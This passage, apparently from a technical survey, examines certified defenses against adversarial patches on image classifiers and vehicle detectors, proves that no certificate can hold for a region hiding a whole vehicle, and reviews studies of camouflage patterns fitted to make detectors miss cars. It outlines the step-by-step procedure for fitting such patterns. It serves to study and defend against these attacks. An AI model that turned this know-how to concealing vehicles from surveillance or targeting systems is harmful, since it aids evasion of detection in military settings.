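CertMask depends on patch size in much the same way as PatchCleanser. It assumes the defender knows the patch's dimensions and that every mask is larger than the patch, and Lyu and colleagues leave unknown sizes to future work. CertMask uses one mask at a time, which leaves more of the scene visible. With masks of 130 by 104 pixels, 73 percent of the frame would always remain visible to the classifier, but any mask that covered all of the paint would also cover the whole vehicle.

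*MRCert* (2026), which aims to certify images that may already contain a patch, uses combinations of up to four masks. Its proof splits into cases by which mask removes the patch, so it also needs a single mask that covers the entire attacked region.

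## Why no method can certify a region that hides the whole vehicle

When the attacked region covers the whole vehicle, both band voting and double masking require the classifier to predict "vehicle" from the background alone. A better algorithm can't avoid this requirement, because it follows from the definition of a certificate.

### Two photographs of one scene

Suppose a fixed camera photographs a truck on a road, then photographs the same road after the truck has left, and the two pictures differ only inside the truck's outline. An attacker who can set every pixel in that outline can turn the first picture into the second by pasting in bare road. A certificate for the first picture guarantees that the model's output stays "vehicle" whatever pixels fill the outline. The model must therefore also output "vehicle" for the picture of the empty road, which is wrong.

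Let x be the picture with the truck, e the picture without it, and D the defended model, whatever its design. As before, r is 0 inside the outline and 1 outside it.

1. The pictures agree outside the outline, so r ⊙ x = r ⊙ e.
2. The attacker may submit r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z for any image z. With z = e, this becomes r ⊙ e + (1 − r) ⊙ e, which is e.
3. A certificate for x means that D answers "vehicle" for every image the attacker may submit. Therefore D(e) = "vehicle".

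We can check this on a strip of four pixels. Let x = (0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.5), with the truck on the middle two pixels, and let e = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The attacker changes both middle pixels to 0.5. The result is e, so D's input contains no trace of the truck.

This limit does not depend on how much of the image the region covers. The distant vehicle in the running example fits inside a 3 percent patch, so a detector certified against that patch at every position would still have to raise a false alarm on the matching empty road.

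Randomized defenses also face this limit. If one answers "vehicle" with at least 90 percent probability whatever fills the vehicle's outline, it does the same when the outline contains only bare road. Other defenses may raise an alert instead of naming a class. Xiang and colleagues describe this as a weaker guarantee in the PatchCleanser paper. Such a defense would have to answer "vehicle" or raise an alert on the empty road, and either would be a false alarm.

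### The price in false alarms

Suppose a test set has 100 pictures with a vehicle and 100 matching pictures without one. Each time a method certifies a vehicle picture for a region that covers the whole vehicle, it must make an error on the matching picture without a vehicle.

| Vehicle pictures with a certificate | Fewest possible false alarms | Highest possible clean accuracy on all 200 |
|---|---|---|
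| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 70 | 70 | 65% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |

A model that answers "vehicle" for every input trivially achieves the result in the bottom row. For regions this large, high certified recall therefore means little unless the test also measures false alarms on matching scenes without a vehicle.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved a general version of this result. They call two examples from different classes adversarially indistinguishable if the attacker can turn both into the same image. Any classifier gets at most one of the two right. For two equally common classes, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach under attack is

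(1 − u)/2,

where u is the share of pairs that remain distinguishable when the examples are paired to suit the attacker best. If all 100 pairs match, u is 0 and the error rate is at least 50 percent, no better than tossing a coin. If 60 of the vehicle pictures have something outside the outline that no empty picture has, u is 0.6 and the minimum is 20 percent, or 40 errors in 200 pictures.

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated this limit for attacks that can change pixels only within a set distance, but the theorem holds for almost any rule about what the attacker may change. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also derives limits that hold for every classifier, because they depend only on the data and the attack.

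### When the right answer changes

In the two-photograph argument, the model keeps its answer after the correct answer has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this error in a model that classifies MNIST digits. The model had a certified accuracy of 87 percent against any attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand, within that limit, to look like other digits. The model agreed with human labels on only 12 percent of the edited images. The proof was mathematically correct, but the changes it covered included some that turn one digit into another.

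A second experiment is closer to a patch attack, because it could change a few pixels by any amount. In the successful cases it altered an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels, or 3.3 percent of the image. For 55 of the 100 images, at least 70 percent of the human judges agreed on a new digit. On the images whose label had changed, an ordinary classifier matched the human answer 80 percent of the time, while a classifier built to resist changes to a few pixels matched it only 38 percent of the time.

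Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict in any set of photographs with small objects, because a small change can completely cover such an object.

### What the surroundings can contribute

The argument assumes there is an empty picture that matches the occupied one everywhere outside the vehicle's outline. But a truck casts a shadow, leaves wheel tracks and may be one of several in a column. If these signs lay outside the attacked region and never appeared without a truck, the matching empty picture would never occur, and the forced false alarm would do no harm.

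However, most of these signs remain after the truck has gone. Its tracks stay in the mud, the road was there before it came, and the rest of the column may still be parked nearby. The shadow is a better cue because it leaves with the truck, but a truck casts hardly any shadow under an overcast sky. A net that extends past the truck may also cover the ground where the shadow would fall.

Surroundings carry information about hidden objects. In *Lift-the-flap*, Zhang, Tseng and colleagues (2019) covered one object in each of 573 photographs with a black box and asked people to name it. The objects came from 80 categories, so a random guess would be right 1.25 percent of the time. People who could sharpen only one spot in an otherwise blurred picture were right 36.7 percent of the time, and people who viewed the picture for 1.6 seconds in a laboratory were right 56.3 percent of the time. But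 they could tell from the black box that an object was there, and a detector has no such cue in an image of a bare road.

Liu, Sarker and colleagues repeated the task with invented objects in *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (2022). They first showed participants short videos of where each kind of object tends to appear. The participants' answers were better than chance but far from perfect. Image models can also use an object's surroundings as clues. All 35 models in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) scored above chance on ImageNet backgrounds with the object absent.

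Radar research suggests that a classifier that relies on the background could fail badly in a new place. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to tell apart ten types of military vehicle in the standard MSTAR radar images. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame 16 pixels wide. The network still named the right type 73.3 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, attribute this kind of result to a spurious correlation between background and vehicle type, created by how the images were collected.

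Shaya then tested a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types imaged by radar in several places. With the vehicle blanked out, accuracy was 75.6 percent on the training scenes but 6.9 percent on new ones. A network given only the position of the blanked square scored 5.2 percent on the new scenes, so the background had contributed almost nothing there. Including the wider background even lowered accuracy on the new scenes, from 30.8 percent for networks given only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings to 22.8 percent for networks given the whole image. These tests measured how well networks identify the vehicle type, so they don't show how well a network can tell from the background whether a vehicle is present.

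An opponent can also choose the background. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that adversarially chosen backgrounds made models misclassify up to 87.5 percent of images even though the models classified the foregrounds correctly. A crew can park the vehicle away from the road, brush out its tracks or drive a false trail into an empty clearing. Each of these changes pixels outside the vehicle's outline. The threat model allows changes only inside it, so a certificate for the outline would no longer apply.

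The surroundings are even less useful for identification. Tracks may be evidence that some heavy vehicle is nearby, but a certificate for the label "tank" would also require the model to answer "tank" when a tractor stands in the same outline.

### Hidden and repainted vehicles

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limit in *ObjectSeeker*, a certified defense for object detectors that doesn't need to know the patch's size, shape or position when it runs. Their threat model allows a patch of any reasonable size, as long as it doesn't cover the entire object. Otherwise, they write, the problem is meaningless, because "not even a human" can detect a completely invisible object. They also state that certification against an unknown or unbounded attacker is impossible, so every certificate still refers to a particular set of patches.

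The ObjectSeeker tests count every labelled object, including small ones that a patch can cover completely. The exclusion does not hold for those objects, and any certificate for them would have to depend on the surroundings.

The exclusion makes sense for a board that stands between the camera and a truck. In the formula for patch attacks, repainting the truck is the same as putting up the board or driving the truck away, because in each case the attacker may replace all of the truck's pixels. But these are physically very different. A truck wrapped in a loud pattern still looks like a truck to a person standing next to it. It keeps its outline, wheels, windows and shadow, though paint can make them harder to see.

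Shading limits the pixels that paint can produce. On a matte truck, the brightness of each pixel is roughly the fraction of light that the paint reflects multiplied by the light that reaches it. On a scale where white paint in full sun has a brightness of 1, no paint can make a side that receives a fifth of full sunlight brighter than 0.2. A sunlit road behind the truck might have a brightness of 0.5, which paint on the shaded side could not match. Even where there is enough light, a painted copy of the background fits from only one viewpoint, because a different stretch of road lies behind the truck when the camera moves.

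The two-photograph argument applies to an attacker who can only paint the truck if, and only if, some paint scheme makes the truck look the same as an empty scene. It is hard to imagine such a scheme for a large truck seen in sunlight from several sides. But if the truck is so far away that it covers 5 by 4 pixels, ordinary dull paint might match the road closely enough for the difference to disappear in the camera's noise. No method could then reliably tell a picture with the truck from one without it.

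A net hung on poles around a vehicle can hide more than paint can. It may cover the wheels and the gun, blur the outline and cast its own shadow. People may still recognize the vehicle from a part that sticks out or from the shape of the mound. But if the net hides every such sign, the photograph would look the same with a stack of crates underneath. The vehicle is then actually invisible, so the exclusion in ObjectSeeker applies.

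The impossibility argument covers far more images than a painter could produce. With three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, an attacker who can set each of the near vehicle's 8,960 pixels to any colour can choose among about 10⁶⁴⁷³³ fillings. A painter who divides the visible surface into 500 patches and has five colours can choose among about 10³⁴⁹ patterns. That is still far too many to test one by one, but it leaves out nearly all of the fillings in the larger set. In most close views, it probably also leaves out the filling that shows the empty road.

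In the ObjectSeeker paper, Xiang and colleagues call their certification over-conservative against physical attacks because they did not model printing or lighting. The impossibility result assumes an attacker with arbitrary control of the pixels, so it does not show that recognizing a repainted vehicle is impossible. A proof for repainted vehicles would need a narrower threat model that describes what paint can do to an image and excludes every image that an empty scene could also produce.

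## Measurements: certified accuracy as the region grows

No useful certificate is possible when the region hides the whole vehicle. Certificates are possible for smaller regions, and researchers have measured how many images remain certified as the region grows. Most published results stop at regions covering 3 percent of the image, but the PatchCleanser experiments include squares much larger than the near vehicle in the running example.

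### PatchCleanser on larger and larger squares

Xiang and colleagues combined PatchCleanser with a vision transformer and tested it on ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. They kept the number of masks at 36, so each mask grew with the patch. The accuracies are their measurements, and the mask column follows from the formulas in the previous sections.

| Patch | Image share | Most that two masks can hide | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
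|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 22 by 22 | 1% | 12% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 32 by 32 | 2% | 16% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| About 39 by 39 | 3% | 19% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 64 by 64 | 8% | 32% | above 80% | 46.1% |
| 112 by 112 | 25% | 65% | above 80% | 20.5% |
| 192 by 192 | 73% | 97% | 0.1% | at most 0.1% |

The last entry follows from the clean accuracy, since a picture with a certificate is also one that the defense classifies correctly. With 1,000 classes, 0.1 percent is what random guessing achieves. (Elsewhere the paper puts the largest tested patch at 62 percent of the image, which would be a square of about 176 pixels, so one of the two numbers is probably a slip.)

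PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls gradually as the patch grows. With a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, four times the area of the 2 percent patch, it certifies almost three quarters as many pictures. With a patch covering a quarter of the image, it still certifies one picture in five.

Clean accuracy hardly changes over the same range, so measuring it alone would not reveal that the protection is disappearing. On a clean picture, PatchCleanser can usually fall back on the most common answer when a few masks lead to a wrong one, but a certificate requires the classifier to be right on all 666 masked versions.

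### Why two earlier defenses reach zero

In the same test, derandomized smoothing and Clipped BagNet certified no pictures against a patch 96 pixels wide. Clipped BagNet (2020) scores many small windows of the picture separately and limits how much any one window can add to the total. The certified accuracy of both defenses falls quickly even at the benchmark sizes.

| Defense | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch | Share lost from 1% to 3% |
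|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% | 11% |
| Derandomized smoothing | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% | 37% |
| Clipped BagNet | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 77% |

Derandomized smoothing's zero certified accuracy at 96 pixels agrees with the ceiling derived from the vote count. Xiang and colleagues say they used the best settings from each defense's own paper, but they don't list the band width. If they followed Levine and Feizi's ImageNet setting of 25 pixels, the ceiling was 88 pixels, but any band wider than 17 pixels would put it below 96.

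As the patch grows, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy depends on what the transformer can recognize in the pixels left after masking, so its large-patch figures are harder to apply to a vehicle.

### What 20.5 percent means for a painted vehicle

The smallest square that contains the near vehicle measures 112 by 112 pixels, one of the tested sizes. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of about one in five at that size was measured on ordinary ImageNet photographs, many of which show a single object that nearly fills the frame. A 112-pixel square leaves part of such an object visible but covers the whole near vehicle, so the same rate may not hold for repainted vehicles.

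If an object measures 200 by 200 pixels, the patch covers at most 31 percent of it. The masks for this patch size are 130 pixels wide, so two of them hide at most 33,800 of the object's 40,000 pixels. At least 6,200 pixels stay visible, which may be enough to recognize a dog by its ear and one paw. In the vehicle's case, the patch covers the same share of the image but 100 percent of the object, so a single mask hides the whole vehicle.

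The experiments give some evidence that certified accuracy falls because the masks cover the object. To save time, Xiang and colleagues also ran PatchCleanser with only four masks. In that setup, the 32-pixel patch requires masks 128 pixels wide, almost the same size as those for a 112-pixel patch. Yet certified accuracy was 44.3 percent on a sample of 5,000 pictures, more than twice the 20.5 percent for the larger patch. The four masks all sit in the corners of the frame, whereas several of the 36 masks used for the larger patch sit over the middle, where the subject usually is. The set of 36 also has many more pairs that must pass, so position may not explain the whole difference.

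Larger objects also had an advantage in their tests, which suggests the same thing, but they measured this only with the 2 percent patch. They used the combined area of the labelled boxes as the object's size. Those boxes include some background, so this measure overstates how much of the picture the object covers.

Estimating certified accuracy for a fully painted vehicle would require the 112-pixel result for only the pictures in which the object fits inside the patch. The published figure pools all object sizes. It probably includes very few pictures in which the patch covered the whole object and the label stayed correct, and in those the label must have come from the surroundings.

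Certified accuracy also depends on the class of object. At 2 percent, PatchCleanser certified every test picture in some classes, including hamsters and rapeseed, but only 4 percent of the pictures of screens and of Appenzellers, a Swiss dog breed. ImageNet has classes that closely resemble these two, such as monitors and televisions for screens and other Swiss mountain dogs for Appenzellers. If that similarity is the reason, a system that has to distinguish tank models would have the same trouble, because a mask can easily hide the few details that differ between them.

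Fewer classes make the task easier. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, certified accuracy was 97.5, 96.4 and 95.3 percent for patches covering 1, 2 and 3 percent of the image. A military classifier might also have only ten classes, but they would look much more alike than ImageNette's, which include churches, golf balls and parachutes.

The first table also shows how much certified accuracy a defender loses by overestimating the patch, because the certification check uses only the declared size. Declaring a 64-pixel patch gives 46.1 percent even if the attacker uses only a 32-pixel sticker, 16 points less than declaring 32 pixels. As Xiang and colleagues note, 46.1 percent is still far more than any earlier defense certified. Declaring 112 pixels to allow for a close vehicle lowers certified accuracy to 20.5 percent.

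### Other shapes and more than one patch

All the figures so far are for squares. Xiang and colleagues also let the attacker use any rectangle with the same area as the 1 percent square, from a compact block to a line one pixel thick across the whole picture. In a separate test, the attacker could use two 1 percent squares. Both tests used 500 random pictures from each dataset.

| What the attacker may use | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
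|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% square | 68.2% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
| Any 1% rectangle | 49.8% | 91.8% | 82.6% |
| One 2% square | 63.2% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Two 1% squares | 45.8% | 89.2% | 76.6% |

On ImageNet, letting the attacker choose the rectangle's shape lowered certified accuracy by 18.4 points, with no increase in the number of pixels attacked. This drop is slightly larger than the one from quadrupling a square's area from 2 to 8 percent of the image, although the samples differ and a result from a sample of 500 can be off by a few points. Splitting a 2 percent square into two halves that the attacker can place separately lowered certified accuracy by 17.4 points.

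These losses matter for vehicles because a vehicle's outline changes with the viewing angle. A truck is tall and narrow from the front and long from the side, so one declared square wastes much of its area in either view, while a list of rectangles causes the kind of loss shown in the second row. Image share alone is therefore a poor predictor of how many certificates will hold.

### How the certified detectors work

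A camera that searches for vehicles needs an object detector. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) was the first certified defense against patches that make a detector miss an object. It runs a certified image classifier over small windows of the picture to find places that seem to contain an object. If an ordinary detector draws no box there, DetectorGuard raises an alert. The alert counts as a success, even though the system then gives no answer. The weak certified classifiers of the time limited its results.

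ObjectSeeker does without a certified classifier. It uses an ordinary detector and blanks out large parts of the picture:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines at equal distances across the picture. For each line, make two copies of the picture, one with each side of the line blanked out. This gives 120 copies.
2. Run the detector on the original picture and on every copy.
3. Drop each box from a copy if a box of the same class from the original covers more than 60 percent of it. This removes most duplicates when there is no attack.
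4. Merge the remaining boxes that largely overlap, and return them together with the boxes from the original.

Any line that misses the patch produces one copy without attacked pixels, so the attacker cannot change what the detector finds in that copy. The attacker can only try to get the resulting box dropped in step 3 by making the detector draw a false box over it in the original picture.

Xiang and colleagues work out how much that trick can achieve. Let G be the labelled box around the object and B the box found in a copy without attacked pixels. A false box must cover more than 60 percent of B to displace it. The attacker would like to cover the part of B that lies off the object first, but whatever is still missing has to come from the part on the object. ObjectSeeker therefore always returns a box that covers more than this fraction of G:

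(0.6 × area of B − area of B outside G) / area of G.

An object is certified if the fraction exceeds the required minimum for every permitted patch position. In the main tests, the minimum was zero, so any guaranteed overlap was enough.

On the near vehicle, the hardest position for a 22-pixel sticker is around the middle. The lines are 8 pixels apart in a 224-pixel picture, so one of the copies shows at least 38 of the vehicle's 112 columns and none of the sticker. If the detector draws a box around just those 38 columns, the formula gives 0.6 × 3,040 / 8,960, or just over 20 percent. The final output then contains a box over at least that much of the vehicle, whatever is printed on the sticker.

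Against a whole-vehicle pattern, ObjectSeeker fails for the same reason as PatchCleanser: every copy without painted pixels is also a copy without the vehicle.

### Certified recall by patch position

Xiang and colleagues sorted patch positions into three groups. A patch is over the object if any of its pixels fall inside the object's labelled box, far from the object if the gap exceeds 10 percent of the image's height and width, and close to it otherwise. They tested a square patch covering 1 percent of the image on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC (20 object classes) and COCO (80 classes). The table shows the results for the YOLOR detector.

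| Photographs | Defense | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, class guaranteed | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, any class | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, class guaranteed | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, any class | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

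DetectorGuard does not guarantee the class, so the fair comparison is with the "any class" rows. It raised false alerts on 5.2 percent of the clean VOC pictures and 2.4 percent of the COCO ones. A second detector, Swin, did worse on COCO but better on VOC, with 68.0 percent for far patches and 22.5 percent for patches over the object.

These percentages count all labelled objects, including those the detector misses without an attack. The researchers set the detector to find 80 percent of the objects on VOC and 60 percent on COCO. Relative to those rates, the figures for patches over the object are about 23 percent on VOC and 26 percent on COCO, so the results on the two datasets are closer than they look.

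The "over" column applies to an attacker who can put the patch anywhere. Positions over the object are the hardest to certify, so certified recall against them was identical to certified recall against all positions together. They are the hardest partly because 47.2 percent of the objects in COCO and 9.7 percent in VOC are smaller than the patch.

The effect of patch size depended on position. When the patch grew from 1 to 10 percent of the image, certified recall barely changed for far and close patches but gradually fell for patches over the object. Far and close patches never touch the object, so their object share stays at zero while their image share grows tenfold. This comparison separates the two shares more clearly than any other in these tests, and the number of certificates followed the object share. A whole-vehicle pattern is the extreme case of a patch over the object.

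Thin patches made little difference to ObjectSeeker's certified recall. On VOC, with patches over the object, it stayed between 16.8 and 21.3 percent for rectangles covering 1 percent of the image, with aspect ratios from 16:1 to 1:16. This test was milder than PatchCleanser's, in which one certificate had to hold against every shape at once.

Two patches were much harder to defend against than one. With two squares of 0.5 percent each, certified recall for patches over the object was 5.1 percent on 200 VOC pictures. Even this figure is optimistic because the researchers checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions.

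A certificate is also weaker than it may seem, because with the minimum overlap at zero, a box that touches one corner of the vehicle counts as finding it, and so does a box around the entire picture. Requiring a larger overlap sharply reduced certified recall for patches over the object. The researchers also built a version that limits how far the box may extend beyond the object. It certified 48.3 percent of VOC objects and 37.8 percent of COCO objects with YOLOR, but only against far patches. This kind of guarantee would be more useful for aiming a camera or a weapon, but it doesn't yet exist for a patch on the vehicle itself.

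### Certificates for pictures that may already contain a patch

All the scores above start from a clean, labelled picture, whereas *MRCert* deals with the pictures a system receives in use. It assumes that every such picture is either clean or differs from a clean one only inside a single square of the declared size.

If the received picture differs from the clean original only inside one square, then repainting that square can restore the original. A proof that the label stays the same for every way of repainting one square of the received picture therefore also covers the original. The system returns the label it would have given without the attack, which is correct only if the model was right about the clean picture.

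Double masking cannot give such a proof for a picture whose patch has fooled the model. The mask that removes the patch restores the original label, so the masked predictions disagree with the unmasked one and the check fails. *MRCert* resolves this disagreement with more masks. For a received picture that appears to contain a patch, it requires at least one first mask after which the prediction stays the same under every combination of three more masks.

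The tests used patches of 16 and 32 pixels, or 0.5 and 2 percent of the image. The table gives the ImageNet results.

| Measure | 16 by 16 | 32 by 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures with a certificate | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| Clean pictures that keep a certificate after any permitted attack | 38.7% | 15.6% |
| Successfully attacked pictures with the right label and a certificate | 35.1% | 24.8% |

The last row comes from one attack on 500 pictures and counts only those the undefended model got wrong. PatchCURE, which uses the same network, scored zero in that row at both patch sizes. The attack targeted that network and not the full defense, so 35.1 percent is not a guaranteed minimum. The guaranteed accuracy, in the middle row, falls by more than half when the patch grows from 0.5 to 2 percent of the image.

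That fall is much steeper than PatchCleanser's because the middle row requires the right label under every combination of four masks. The network processes the picture in 14 strips, each 16 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch can touch three strips, so four masks can hide 12 of the 14. A 48-pixel patch can touch four strips, so four masks can hide all 14. *MRCert* states, consistent with this, that PatchCURE certifies no picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger, a task that has the same four-mask condition.

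The near vehicle is more than twice that wide. It can touch eight vertical strips, so that two masks hide the whole picture, or six horizontal strips, so that three masks do. Even the certificate for a clean picture has to hold under three masks, so at the vehicle's size this version of MRCert has nothing left to recognize. The MRCert paper leaves larger patches to future work.

CertMask reports gains at the 32-pixel benchmark size, but its voting rule still lacks a proof. Neither defense extends certified results closer to the size of a whole vehicle. Among the defenses described so far, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of 20.5 percent for a 112-pixel square remains the closest to a certificate at vehicle scale, subject to the reservations above about what that square left visible.

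A repainted vehicle also falls outside MRCert's premise. Compared with a photograph of the vehicle in its ordinary paint, the received picture is not clean, and the change is too large to fit in a 32-pixel square. MRCert cannot detect this. If the pattern makes the classifier output "barn" under every combination of three masks, MRCert issues a certificate for "barn", which guarantees nothing about the classifier's output for the vehicle in its ordinary paint. *DorPatch* (2024) showed that this kind of failure is a practical concern. Its attack spreads changes across the picture so that no single mask covers them, and PatchCleanser fails to catch the resulting wrong answers.

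## Experiments with patterns that cover a whole vehicle

An attack can fail even where no certificate rules it out, so certified figures don't measure how often detectors miss a painted vehicle. Since 2018, researchers have tried to measure this by covering cars with patterns designed to fool a particular detector. Nearly all of these cars were scale models or existed only in a simulator.

### Why researchers moved beyond patches

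Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) explain in *FCA* why attacks on vehicles moved beyond the flat patch. A patch drops out of view when the car turns, shrinks to a few pixels from far away, and is hidden by anything parked in front of it.

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of the extra coverage, using an older attack, Dual Attention Suppression (DAS), that paints only the roof, hood and doors. They ran it in that form and again over the full surface, stuck each printed pattern on a toy car and took 144 photographs. The table gives the share of photographs in which each detector found the car.

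| Detector | Ordinary paint | Roof, hood and doors | Full surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 100% | 100% | 94.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 88.9% | 65.3% | 43.1% |
| SSD | 78.5% | 52.1% | 43.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 96.5% | 68.1% | 45.8% |

The car stayed the same size in the pictures, but the pattern covered more of it. As in the ObjectSeeker tests, covering a larger share of the object made the attack easier.

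A full-surface pattern also stays partly visible when something blocks the view. In close-up renderings, the pattern from *FCA* (Full-coverage Camouflage Attack) fooled YOLOv5 in 96 percent of cases even with at least 70 percent of the car body hidden. At about three times the distance, the figure was 73 percent.

### Fitting and testing a pattern

Nobody can repaint a real car thousands of times, so most teams work with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and a model of a civilian car such as the Audi e-tron. The usual procedure is:

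1. Render the car with the current pattern from one camera position and place it in a street scene.
2. Run the detector and record its confidence that there is a car at that spot.
3. Calculate which change of colour at each point of the pattern would lower that confidence, and make a small change in that direction.
4. Repeat with other angles, distances and backgrounds.
5. Apply the finished pattern, take pictures from all around the car and compare the detections with those for the same car in ordinary paint.

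Some teams then print the pattern and stick it on a scale model.

Step 3 usually requires the detector's weights, so each team fits its pattern to one detector. The team then tests the pattern on other detectors, because a real attacker may not know which one is in use. The simulator studies from *FCA* onwards all fitted their patterns to YOLOv3, a detector from 2018.

Most of these experiments report average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 percent that combines how many cars a detector finds with how many of its boxes are wrong. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the labelled box is at least half the area the two cover together. This rule is stricter than the one in the main ObjectSeeker tests, where any guaranteed overlap was enough.

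### CAMOU, FCA and a change of renderer

CAMOU, by Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2018), repeated one small pattern over the whole car. CARLA's renderer cannot calculate how a change in the pattern changes the picture, so they trained a neural network to imitate the renderer and the detector, and used the network to improve the pattern.

Wang and colleagues used a renderer that does allow this calculation, and their pattern covered the whole car except the windows, tires and lights. In 3,000 simulated pictures, YOLOv5 found the car 92.1 percent of the time in ordinary paint and 32.1 percent of the time with the pattern. Faster R-CNN's detection rate fell from 86.0 to 34.0 percent. On the toy car, YOLOv5 scored 65.3 percent and Faster R-CNN 24.3 percent with this pattern, compared with 72.2 and 44.4 percent with CAMOU's.

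Much of the simulated effect depended on the renderer. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) transferred the FCA pattern to Unreal Engine 4, the graphics software that CARLA runs on. YOLOv3's AP was 52.1 percent on pictures from the original renderer and 92.3 percent after the transfer, close to the 99.6 percent for ordinary paint. They observed that reflections on the metallic surface, which the original renderer could not show, hid most of the texture.

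The paper's own pattern, fitted using a renderer that imitates light and shadow in Unreal Engine, remained effective after the same transfer, with the detector's AP rising only from 1.3 to 7.3 percent.

### How much of the effect is deliberate

A detector may miss a painted car because the pattern exploits a weakness in that detector, or because the car looks unlike any it was trained on. Separating these causes requires a pattern that nobody has fitted to a detector. Suryanto and colleagues included two such patterns, a random one and one they call naive camouflage. The table shows AP for cars and scenes they had not used for fitting, over 14,400 pictures per pattern. The last column shows the drop in AP caused by naive camouflage as a share of the drop caused by ACTIVE's pattern.

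| Detector | Ordinary paint | Random pattern | Naive camouflage | ACTIVE | Share of drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (fitted) | 86.0% | 66.9% | 60.7% | 22.6% | 40% |
| YOLOv7 | 92.5% | 85.7% | 69.6% | 41.6% | 45% |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 83.2% | 69.6% | 55.7% | 30.4% | 52% |
| Sparse R-CNN | 82.6% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 42.0% | 46% |
| Deformable DETR | 83.8% | 47.8% | 49.9% | 14.7% | 49% |
| PVT | 88.6% | 78.4% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 57% |

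Camouflage that had not been fitted to any detector produced roughly half of the effect. The rest is the best available estimate of what fitting added, and it is large on every detector, including the five not used in the fitting.

Older fitted patterns look much weaker when compared with this control. YOLOv7 had an AP of 82.7 percent with CAMOU's pattern, a smaller drop than naive camouflage caused. In a separate test on the Audi, YOLOv3 scored 76.9 percent with FCA's pattern and 70.0 percent with the random one. Without the control, one might have credited both methods with fooling the detector, when any unusual paint would have worked as well.

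The control is limited because it is a single camouflage pattern, and part of its effect may come from colours that resemble the background, which would make the car harder for anyone to see. ACTIVE's pattern also had to match common background colours, which made it less effective. In another test, dropping that requirement lowered YOLOv3's AP from 28.2 to 20.2 percent.

Suryanto and colleagues also wrapped the pattern around a 1:10 model of a Tesla and took 240 photographs. YOLOv3's AP was 8.8 percent on the patterned car and 90.8 percent on an identical model car in ordinary paint. YOLOv7's was 48.8 percent and 95.0 percent, respectively. They report no results for a model car in naive camouflage, so they compare the pattern with unfitted ones only in simulation.

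### Gradient calibration and R-PGA

Newer methods fit the pattern more thoroughly. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses two problems in step 3. A distant car takes up few pixels, so a picture of it gives corrections for only some points of the pattern. The method fills the gaps by copying each correction to nearby points. Different views can also give opposite corrections at the same point. The method starts with the correction from the view where the attack is doing worst, then removes from the others whatever repeats or opposes it.

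They tested the pattern from eight heights in steps of 2 degrees around the car, which makes 1,440 views at each of five distances.

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, replaced the simplified model of the car with a reconstruction from photographs. The reconstruction represents the car as a cloud of small blurred ellipsoids and stores the paint's colour separately from the light falling on it, so the pattern can be fitted under many kinds of lighting. The method also returns more often to the views in which the detector still finds the car. To compare it fairly with earlier methods, they built the reconstruction for their main test from CARLA pictures. The test covered 4,320 views, combining 18 directions, ten camera angles, four distances and six kinds of weather.

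| Detector | Ordinary paint, 2025 test | Gradient calibration | Ordinary paint, 2026 test | R-PGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (fitted) | 90.2% | 2.2% | 52.5% | 2.3% |
| YOLOX | 95.3% | 22.7% | 74.0% | 3.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7% | 14.6% | 57.1% | 2.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.7% | 28.1% | 62.7% | 5.7% |
| DETR (2025), Deformable DETR (2026) | 97.6% | 6.3% | 58.8% | 2.1% |
| PVT | 90.4% | 28.3% | 73.1% | 25.2% |
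| DINO | not tested | not tested | 89.9% | 74.2% |
| GLIP | not tested | not tested | 93.9% | 67.5% |

The 2026 figures for ordinary paint are low partly because the test included fog, darkness and views from straight overhead. In the 2025 test, YOLOv3's AP for a car in ordinary paint was also low, at 45.3 percent, from an elevation angle of 60 degrees. Not every miss in such views can therefore be credited to the pattern.

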